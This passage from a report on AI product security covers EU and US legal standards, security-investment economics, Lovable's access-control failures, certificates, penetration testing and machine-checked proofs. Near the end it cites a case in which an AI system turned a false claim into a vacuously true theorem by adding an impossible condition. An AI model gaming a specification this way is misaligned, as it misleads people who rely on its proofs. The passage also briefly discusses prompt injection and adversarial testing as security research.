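None of these attacks targeted WhatsApp's service. All of them require someone to handle the machine, and Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a customer worried about remote hackers, but less reassuring for one worried about the provider, whose staff can physically reach the server. The provider also controls the locked cages, cameras and careful purchasing that make tampering harder.

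Confidential computing is still a large improvement. An employee with the right permissions could otherwise read a message from his desk, but now he has to get into a data center, attach equipment to the right server and avoid being noticed. It would be very hard to do this to millions of people at once, or to pick out one person if the relay works.

The provider loses much of its ability to detect abuse. It can run a classifier inside the virtual machine and refuse bad requests, but nobody can read the refused requests to check whether the classifier was wrong, and engineers get no real examples to improve it with. Anonymous credentials can limit how often someone uses the service, but they make it hard to notice that one person has tried twenty versions of a forbidden request, or to ban that person. The classifier could send an alert with an account number when it finds something serious.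 But then users would have to trust whoever decides what is serious, and an alert might again expose people who were frightened or just curious.

This is a modest loss for group chat summaries, because few people could do much harm with one. It would be much greater for a general chatbot that can write malware. The chatbot's provider could ask users to report bad answers and attach the conversation if they choose, but criminals won't report the answers that helped them.

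A company in OpenAI's position has a clear reason to want chats that it can neither read nor keep, because it couldn't hand them over. During the dispute with the Times, OpenAI said it planned long-term to add more security features to keep users' data private. If it had kept no readable chats from the start, the publishers could not have counted the copied articles in them. A family that wanted to know what a chatbot had told their son before he died could then find out only if he had left a copy on his phone.

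## The legal tests of adequate security

European and American law generally require security in proportion to the risk, so a pharmacy that stores questions about psychiatric medication has to do more than a shop that stores questions about lamps. Neither requires a company to prevent every breach. Judges and regulators have to decide, usually after something has gone wrong, whether a particular company did enough.

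### GDPR Article 32

The EU's main rule is Article 32 of the GDPR. It covers controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. The pharmacy is a controller, and its model provider is normally a processor. Both must take measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk".

To decide what security is appropriate, a company has to consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. It also has to consider how likely and how severe the risks are to people's rights and freedoms. If a leak could lead to a pharmacy customer losing her job, the risk is serious even if the pharmacy would lose nothing.

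The article gives four examples of suitable measures. A company can encrypt data or replace names with codes, keep its systems confidential, intact and available, make sure it can restore data after an incident, and regularly test whether its protections work. The company must use these "as appropriate", so it may leave one out if it has a good reason.

According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), the first EU judgment specifically about these requirements was the Court of Justice's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's systems and published personal data from them. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail,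 assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because outsiders had carried out the attack and she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

The Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk, not eliminating it. It requires controllers to be able to show that they complied, which would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

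However, the burden of proof is on the agency, which has to show that its measures were appropriate. The Court reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect. A taxpayer can't inspect the agency's servers, so she would probably struggle to prove that its security was inadequate. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep records of their risk assessments and tests, because a company that took sensible precautions but wrote nothing down may have trouble proving that it took them.

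National courts must judge a company's security measures in two stages. They first identify the risks of a breach, including their likelihood and consequences for people. Then they ask whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the costs and the kind of processing. They must also examine how the company applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, so a well-written security policy that nobody followed won't help much. An expert's report can be useful, but a court can't treat it as always necessary or as sufficient on its own.

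The pharmacy with no row-level security would probably fail this test. A leak of psychiatric diagnoses would be severe, the attack needs only a browser, and the missing protection takes two lines of code. The ChatGPT cache bug of March 2023 is a harder case because the fault was in a widely used library. A court would have to decide whether a careful company would have already been using the check that OpenAI added afterwards.

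The tax agency also argued that it could not be liable for an attack by criminals who didn't work for it. The Court of Justice rejected this as a general defense. A controller is responsible for a criminal's breach if it made the breach possible by neglecting its duties. The controller can escape liability by proving that its neglect did not cause the damage. Suppose the pharmacy had never tested its backups, and a thief then copied its database through an unrelated flaw. The pharmacy would have violated Article 32, but the untested backups would not have caused the theft.

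The Court also ruled that fear of misuse can count as damage, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023). This matters for leaked chats because someone whose messages about suicide were stolen may suffer for years without learning whether anybody read them. The Court left it to the Bulgarian courts to decide whether the agency's security had been adequate.

### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

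Two newer EU laws add security duties for particular products, whether or not they handle personal data. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

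The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The recitals attribute the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and of the national bodies that would supervise compliance.

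A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and stay outside Article 15 indefinitely if it left the design alone. But AI products change often, so how long they stay exempt may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

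Article 15 of the AI Act would not have covered most of the apps that exposed people's chats, even if it had already applied, because an app that passes general questions to a language model is not usually high-risk under the Act, however revealing the questions are. Article 32 of the GDPR applies to such an app if it handles the data of people in the EU.

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115* extends this, where appropriate, to the model's entire lifecycle. *Article 55* has applied since August 2, 2025, and the omnibus didn't postpone it. Providers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes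 the existing code as adequate for this purpose.

Article 55 mainly protects the public from a stolen or sabotaged model. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without the provider's safeguards. A provider that guarded the parameters well but left its customers' chats in an open database might satisfy Article 55 while violating Article 32 of the GDPR.

Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in both articles and want standards and benchmarks that connect the legal terms with machine learning research. Without these, a developer can hardly tell how much resistance to poisoned data is "appropriate".

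The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a law firm's guide, defines as software or hardware together with its remote data processing. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists security by design among the law's main aims and says manufacturers remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities after a product goes on sale. The act also requires secure default settings where the product's risks justify them. Secure defaults would help with the open databases, because many developers had never turned the protection on.

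Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, an app that a user installs on a phone is a product with digital elements, but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a covered product. The pharmacy's phone app would be covered, probably along with the server behind it, while a chatbot on the pharmacy's website might not be, even if customers ask both the same questions.

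Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. The remaining duties apply from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Products sold before then generally fall under those duties only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The reporting duty, however, covers old products too, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

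| Rule | Whom it covers | What it demands | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors of personal data | Security appropriate to the risk to people | Since May 25, 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From December 2, 2027 (sensitive uses) or August 2, 2028 (regulated products) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Since August 2, 2025 |
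| Cyber Resilience Act | Software and hardware products, including installed apps | Secure design, handling of vulnerabilities, reporting | Reporting since September 11, 2026; the rest from December 11, 2027 |

Some products fall under several of these rules. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. It must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. The omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact.

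### The FTC's two powers

The United States has no general federal law on data security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

A practice is deceptive if a company misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If the pharmacy says it encrypts every chat but doesn't, the FTC can act without deciding how much security a pharmacy ought to have, because it can hold the pharmacy to its own claim.

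Unfairness doesn't require a broken promise. The FTC has to show that a practice

- causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
- which they could not reasonably avoid, and
- which benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

A customer cannot test the pharmacy's access rules before she types her question, so poor security usually meets the second condition. The third condition requires comparing costs and benefits.

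The hotel company Wyndham argued that the FTC could not use this power against poor security. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken payment card data from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham's hotels had stored card numbers in readable text and that one system used "micros", the name of the company that made it, as both username and password.

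In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court sided with the FTC. Wyndham had argued that the FTC's theory would also let the agency sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had fallen. Wyndham also argued that it had not been told what standard to meet. The court found that the unfairness test itself was sufficient notice, especially since hackers had already broken into Wyndham's systems twice before the third attack. Wyndham later settled.

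LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did better. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients to other users of the program's network. A security company found the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later gave the information to the FTC. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal data.

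Another appeals court threw out this order in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, but held that the order was too vague to enforce because it told LabMD to overhaul its security program without saying how. If the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order, the court reasoned, the FTC's expert would say that a reasonable program needed a certain measure, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the order would give the trial judge no way to choose between them.

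The two rulings are compatible because *Wyndham* concerned whether a company could be liable for unreasonable security, while *LabMD* concerned what an order may require of a company found liable. The distinction matters because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties for every violation of an order. The *LabMD* court was perhaps too pessimistic about judges, who routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, often after hearing experts who disagree. But it is fair to want clearer rules before punishing somebody for breaking them. The FTC has since written more specific orders, which may require encryption, yearly testing or limits on access.

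The FTC's 2024 case against Verkada used both powers. Verkada sells security cameras with software that can search footage for a particular face. According to the FTC, an intruder got into the company's systems in March 2021 and could watch live video from more than 150,000 cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The FTC alleged that Verkada had neglected basic protections and had misled customers about its security and its compliance with health privacy rules. Verkada agreed to a detailed security program with outside assessments. It also paid a $2.95 million penalty, but for marketing emails that broke a different law.

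In 2026 the FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

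A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company broke the law. If the FTC brings a case, deception may be the easier claim to prove. AI developers publish long policies about how they protect users and test their models, and the agency could compare those policies with the subpoenaed documents. An unfairness claim about a new kind of failure, such as an agent that reveals a secret after a prompt injection, would be harder to prove because the FTC would have to show that better protection existed at a reasonable cost.

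### What a precaution is worth

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of the economic test behind "reasonable" in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. In terms of data security, a company should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of a breach × loss from a breach.

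Suppose the pharmacy already spends $100,000 a year on security and has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach each year. For another $50,000, it could have an outside team test its access rules, which would cut the chance to 8 percent. A breach would cost the pharmacy $2 million in legal fees, fines and lost business. It would also cost the pharmacy's 300,000 customers an average of $20 each, or $6 million in total. Most would lose nothing, but a few would lose a job or pay for months of therapy.

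If the pharmacy counts only its own losses, the tests would save it 0.02 × $2 million = $40,000 a year, so it won't pay $50,000 for them. If it also counts its customers' losses, the tests would save 0.02 × $8 million = $160,000 a year and are well worth the price.

The same comparison can show how much the pharmacy should spend altogether. Assume that its annual chance of a breach depends on its spending *z* as follows:

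probability = 0.2 / (1 + *z* / 100,000).

With no spending, the chance is 20 percent. The first $100,000 halves it, and each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The table shows the pharmacy's yearly cost (its spending plus its own expected loss), its customers' expected loss, and the total.

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Pharmacy's cost | Customers' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
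| $0 | 20% | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,600,000 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| $150,000 | 8% | $310,000 | $480,000 | $790,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| $500,000 | 3.3% | $567,000 | $200,000 | $767,000 |

The pharmacy's own cost is lowest when it spends $100,000, but the total cost is lowest at $300,000. If it spent the larger amount, its own cost would rise by $100,000 a year and its customers would save $300,000. A pharmacy that correctly minimized only its own cost would therefore spend a third of the right amount. Spending $500,000 would be too much even with customers' losses counted, because the last $200,000 would prevent only about $133,000 of expected losses.

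Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied this problem in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They found that under certain assumptions a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. One of the two families of curves they considered shows where the number comes from. Let *v* be the probability of a breach with no spending, *L* the loss from a breach, and *k* a measure of how quickly spending reduces the probability, which is then *v*e^(−*kz*). The company wants to minimize

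*z* + *v*e^(−*kz*) × *L*.

The best amount is the one at which an extra dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

*z* = ln(*kvL*) / *k*.

As a share of the expected loss *vL*, this is ln(*x*) / *x*, where *x* is *kvL*. The share reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 36.8 percent, when *x* equals e, about 2.72.

If *x* is below 1, security spending is so ineffective that the company should spend nothing. If *x* is very large, a small amount removes nearly all the risk, so there is no reason to spend more. The company should spend the largest share of its expected loss when *x* is somewhere in between. The pharmacy's curve belongs to the other family, for which the limit on spending is lower, at 25 percent of the expected loss. The pharmacy's expected loss without any spending is $400,000, so its $100,000 is exactly at that limit.

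The 37 percent figure is a maximum, and a company that used it as a target would often overspend. The figure also depends on the shape of the curve. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), constructed a curve that met the model's basic conditions but justified spending up to 50 percent, and slightly weaker conditions allowed close to 100 percent. The model assumes that the company knows the probability and size of its losses, which hardly any company does for something as new as an agent that reads its customers' email.

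Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added other people's losses to the model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). They found that a company should spend more to account for those losses, with the increase limited to 37 percent of their expected value. In the pharmacy's case, the customers' expected loss with no security is $1.2 million, so the increase could be at most about $440,000. The actual increase of $200,000 is well below that.

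The law can correct the underspending by making the company pay for its customers' losses through fines and compensation, but only if regulators investigate and people sue. The Bulgarian woman asked for about €510. The tax agency would pay €255,000 if 500 people each won that amount, and about €3.1 billion if all 6 million did. An agency that expected to pay only the smaller amount would have little financial reason to spend more on security.

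Both legal systems in principle count customers' losses when judging what a company should have done. Article 32 refers to risks to people, and the FTC's unfairness test to consumer injury. Both also allow for the company's costs. In an opinion before the Bulgarian ruling, an adviser to the Court of Justice said that courts should weigh people's interests against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity, according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*. A small company may therefore be allowed weaker security than a large one. But that should not excuse a two-person startup that collects psychiatric histories, because it could choose not to collect them.

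For the most common failures, these calculations are hardly necessary. An access rule that takes an afternoon to write and test is worth having if it removes even a small risk of exposing strangers' passport numbers. The economic test is more useful for expensive choices, such as whether to run a model on special hardware that hides chats from the provider.

### Who is responsible for an insecure app

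Even when a precaution is worth taking, it can be unclear who should take it. The dispute over CVE-2025-48757 is about who was responsible for preventing the missing or weak access rules that Matt Palmer found in apps built with Lovable. A CVE number is a public label that identifies a specific security flaw.

According to the record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable itself had an insufficient row-level security policy up to April 15, 2025, which let attackers read or write to the databases of generated sites without signing in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that attackers could automate the attack. The record is labeled "disputed" because Lovable says that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's version, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), contains the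 same description and objection.

Lovable has a reasonable argument. Only the owner of an app knows what it is for. A shop's price list and a clinic's patient list are both tables in a database, but only the price list should be visible to strangers. If Lovable blocked access to everything, many apps would stop working, and owners might remove the protection without understanding it. Companies that rent out servers or databases also commonly leave customers to configure them, and few people would blame a hosting company if a customer published a secret file. Palmer's test succeeded on only about a tenth of the apps he tried. A vendor can fix a normal software flaw with one release for everybody, but here each app needed rules that suited its own data.

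The GDPR gives this argument some support. An app's owner usually decides why and how the app collects personal data. This makes the owner the controller, who has to prove that the app's security was appropriate. Saying that an AI wrote the app would be a weak defense.

Lovable's comparison with a hosting company is only partly right, because a hosting company doesn't write its customers' software. Lovable's AI wrote the apps, including the requests they sent to the database, and people pay for it largely because they can't write or check such code themselves. A customer who has never heard of row-level security can accept responsibility for it in a contract, but that doesn't enable her to notice when it is missing. Lovable's early security scan made this worse. By Palmer's account, it didn't check whether a rule worked, yet a clean result gave owners some reason to think their apps were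 safe.

Lovable can also prevent the problem with much less work. If the owners of the roughly 4,000 apps flagged in Crissy Field's survey each needed half a day to learn about access rules and fix their own, it would take them 2,000 working days, or about eight years of one person's work, and many would never start. Lovable could instead have its AI write restrictive rules by default, test every app with an account that should have no rights, and ask the owner in plain English before making a table public: "Should strangers be able to read your customers' messages?" The owner would still decide, which answers the objection that only the owner knows what the app is for.

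EU law doesn't clearly give Lovable this job. If Lovable hosts an app's data, it is probably a processor with its own duties under Article 32 of the GDPR. If the data is in the owner's own Supabase account, Lovable may not be processing it once the app is running, and the GDPR doesn't directly regulate companies just for making software that others use. The Cyber Resilience Act does regulate software makers, but it may not cover Lovable or most of its apps because people use them through a browser. In the United States, the FTC could argue that unsafe defaults are unfair to the people whose data they expose, but it would have to show that Lovable, and not just the owner, caused the injury.

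The fairest division makes Lovable responsible for the rules its AI writes or omits, and the owner responsible for what the app collects, whom the owner gives access to, and what happens after a warning. Their contract can determine which of them ultimately pays, but not what either owes the roughly 500 people whose email addresses Linkable exposed, because those people never signed it.

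## How to judge whether an AI product is secure enough

Legal terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" give the pharmacy's engineers little idea of what to check before a launch. Customers have even less information. They may see certification logos and a promise to take security seriously, but the pharmacy could display both with no row-level security on its database.

### Claims that a test could disprove

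Nobody can test the claim that a chatbot is "secure", because it doesn't mention an attacker, any particular data or the settings in use. An engineer can test a claim like this:

> With our default settings, a customer with her own account and a browser's developer tools cannot read or change another customer's conversations. In October, an outside team tried to do this with every type of request in version 4.2 and failed.

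The answer may be different for another attacker. A former husband may know the customer's birth date and where she keeps her phone. A thief with a supplier's credentials doesn't need the pharmacy's app. An intelligence service that badly wants one person's prescriptions will probably get them, and a pharmacy shouldn't promise otherwise.

The data also matters, since protection that is good enough for a shopping list may be too weak for a psychiatric history. Default settings matter too, because a product can support a protection without turning it on. Every exposed Supabase app in Crissy Field's survey had a database that supported row-level security. Finally, the claim needs a version and a date, because an update can remove a protection that worked the week before.

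### What the main standards cover

A company that wants outsiders to trust its security can follow a published standard, and for some standards it can pay an independent assessor to check that it complies.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), usually called EN 304 223, is a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI (2025) released an earlier version that April as a technical specification, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions covering five phases of a system's life. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the risks the standard addresses include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. ETSI doesn't certify products, so a company can simply declare that it follows the standard.

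The US equivalent, NIST's Cyber AI Profile, is unfinished. A preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was open for comment from December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defense and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST held working sessions in April and May 2026 and planned to release a fuller public draft that year. According to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency is still reviewing comments. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" in most places. The profile will be voluntary, and any claim to comply with it today can refer only to a draft.

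ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a company manages information security in general. The company has to identify its risks, choose controls, make people responsible for them and check that they work. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, and the company must explain which it uses. The much newer ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, has a similar structure but covers the management of AI, including its effects on people. Independent certification bodies audit companies against both standards. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

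In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives the accountants' opinion of the design of those controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

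| Standard | What it covers | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | The company, or an assessor it hires | Published December 2025 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | AI security, AI for defense, AI-enabled attacks | The company | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | An independent certification body | In force, 2022 edition |
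| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | An independent certification body | In force, 2023 edition |
| SOC 2 | A service's controls, always including security | An independent accounting firm | In use |

### What a certificate leaves out

Suppose the pharmacy has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its head office and a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year ending in June 2026. It launched the chatbot that September. Both documents are genuine, but neither covers the chatbot.

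Even if both did, the auditors would mostly have checked the pharmacy's procedures. They might look at a sample of software changes and confirm that a second engineer had approved each one. But if neither engineer knew about row-level security, a change could pass the audit and still expose every conversation. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't set a pass mark for a particular model. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if prompt injection worked ten times as often on one company's chatbot as on the other's.

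Another common gap is that a SOC 2 report may exclude the controls of companies the service relies on. The pharmacy's report, for example, might not cover the model provider that receives every question. A business customer can ask for the full report and look up the excluded suppliers, the dates and any controls that failed, but the woman with the lithium question usually sees only the SOC 2 logo.

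Certificates still have some value. A company that has passed several audits probably has someone whose job is to cancel a departing employee's access, which a two-person startup may not. But certificates are weak evidence about a specific feature, and AI companies release new features frequently.

### Scans and simulated attacks

A configuration scan compares a system's settings with a list of known mistakes. It is easy enough to run before every release, and it can reliably find a table with no row-level security. It is much less reliable for checking whether a rule is correct, which was the weakness of Lovable's early scan.

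Anthropic described how a user who belonged to two organizations could exploit the consent flaw in Supabase's AI assistant. A tester with one ordinary account would not have found the flaw, and neither would a scan that only looked for a consent check.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls errors of this kind logic bugs, in which the software breaks unwritten rules about how it should work. Automated tools often look for crashes, but logic bugs rarely cause them. For example, a database that sends customer 413's messages to customer 412 appears to be working. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

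In a penetration test, people attack the system with the owner's permission. They can find logic bugs, such as one customer being able to read another's messages, because they know what each user should be allowed to see. But a report with "no critical findings" means little if the testers had only two days and no account to sign in with. A buyer should ask how long the testers had, which accounts they used, what was off limits and whether they tested the fixes.

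The pharmacy can automate the most important part. Suppose its app makes 40 types of request. A program could send each one as another customer, as a visitor who hasn't signed in and as an employee without permission, and try to read, add, change and delete data each time. That gives at most

40 × 3 × 4 = 480 checks,

which a computer can run in minutes before every release.

Adversarial testing looks for ways to make the model itself misbehave, for example with prompt injection. A clean result is less reassuring than it sounds. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, the highest success rate *p* that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is given by

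(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*.

If 300 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, and at that rate an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about ten times. This estimate assumes that real attacks resemble the test attacks, but real attackers can study the defense and try something new.

The model provider's published test results also can't replace the pharmacy's own tests, because the provider did not test the model with the pharmacy's instructions, documents and tools. A tool that sends email, for example, can allow a model that was harmless in a chat window to do damage.

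### Machine-checked proofs

A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a formal proof can cover every possible input up to some limit. Such proofs used to take a lot of labor. The one for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

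The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Each library has one or more small test programs, called fuzz harnesses, which pass the input to some of the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems. Claude wrote the proofs and the proof checker Rocq verified them, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning or read the proofs, which were typically 600,000 lines long.

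*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) specifies an exact property for its test program, a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without violating memory safety or failing an assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). This holds for every response from the operating system and every memory layout in the model.

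This guarantee is valuable because memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, can let an attacker steal secrets or take over a machine. The project also found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would probably miss because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

But each theorem covers only what its harness does. Lim and colleagues give the example of a made-up library that reads data in pieces. The harness opens a 64-byte file, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof correctly shows that this never goes wrong. A real program might read 40 bytes and then ask for 40 more. Only 24 are left, but the library compares the second request with the size of the whole file, so it reads 16 bytes of memory that it shouldn't.

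They also examined 29 of the 32 subjects with published proofs. On average, the harnesses called only 22.1 percent of the functions that a library offers to other programs. Lim and colleagues wrote broader harnesses that reached 89.3 percent and allowed many sequences of calls, and testing with these revealed new bugs. Nobody has proved the broader harnesses safe yet, which will be harder because a proof has to cover sequences of any length.

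The proofs also apply only to specific compiled programs. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version, so a company that runs the old version gets no guarantee. The proofs also don't directly cover the same code compiled for Intel or Arm processors, which the pharmacy's servers probably use.

A proof can also rest on a mistaken description of the hardware. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The verification took 102 days and 1.6 million lines of proof. The team found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard description of the RISC-V processor that the proof relied on. They stress that they proved one precise theorem, not that xv6 is free of bugs.

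*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of a valid but worthless proof. An AI system had to formalize the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) It added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the theorem is true but applies to no actual case. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but readers can check this example themselves.

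The pharmacy would want a different theorem:

for every request *r* and message *m*, if the database returns *m* in answer to *r*, then the customer signed in for *r* owns *m*.

If somebody proved this only for requests from signed-in customers, the theorem could be true while strangers read everything without signing in, as happened at Linkable after its first fix. Even a proof for all requests would not cover copies in the pharmacy's logs or at the model provider. The no-crash proofs don't address access rules, so an app could use only verified libraries and still show one customer's chats to another.

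### Lovable's 48 days

Lovable's authorization failure of April 2026 shows how default settings and a badly handled report can keep data exposed. On March 3, the security researcher @weezerOSINT told the company's bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws, that anyone with a free account could read other people's projects. Getting a project's source code took as few as five requests, according to The Next Web, and the code sometimes contained the project's database credentials. One affected project, which belonged to the Danish nonprofit Connected Women in AI, had a database of people's names, job titles and customer numbers from the payment company Stripe.

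The researcher published the flaw on April 20, 48 days after reporting it. In a test described by The Stack, a free Lovable account could read an older project but not a new one. Lovable had made new projects private by default in December 2025. According to The Next Web, Lovable fixed the flaw for new projects only, then marked a follow-up report as a duplicate and closed it.

Lovable's explanation changed within a day. CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility* reproduces two of its statements. Lovable first denied a data breach, said the concerns were about projects set to "public", and blamed unclear documentation. It later said it had previously blocked access to the chats in public projects, but had accidentally restored it in February while changing its permissions system. HackerOne, which handled its bug reports, had closed the researchers' reports because its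 staff thought the chats were meant to be visible. Lovable said it reversed the change as soon as it learned of this, and admitted that pointing to the documentation had not been enough.

If Lovable's second statement is right, the chats had been readable for at least 51 days before the disclosure, rather than 48, because the change happened by February 28 at the latest. The two accounts also describe somewhat different failures. The Next Web's covers source code and credentials as well as chats, while Lovable's second statement mainly explains the chats.

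HackerOne's mistake is understandable because Lovable had long treated public chats as normal, and it was Lovable's job to tell HackerOne what had changed. It would also have helped to require an employee who knows the system to try to reproduce any report about other people's passwords or private messages before anyone closed it. Testing whether a second account could open an old project's chat would have caught the February mistake before it reached users.

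The argument about what "public" means resembles the one over shared ChatGPT links. Someone who makes a project public may want visitors to use her finished app but not read the chat where she pasted a database password. A safer default would have kept the app visible and the chats private until she chose to share them.

Changing the default for new projects did not protect old ones. Lovable could have made every old project private and asked its owner whether to publish it again. This would have broken some pages that people wanted to share, but their owners could have restored them in a minute. Sifted reports that in May 2025 Lovable stopped companies with paid enterprise accounts from making new projects public, more than six months before it changed the default for everyone else.

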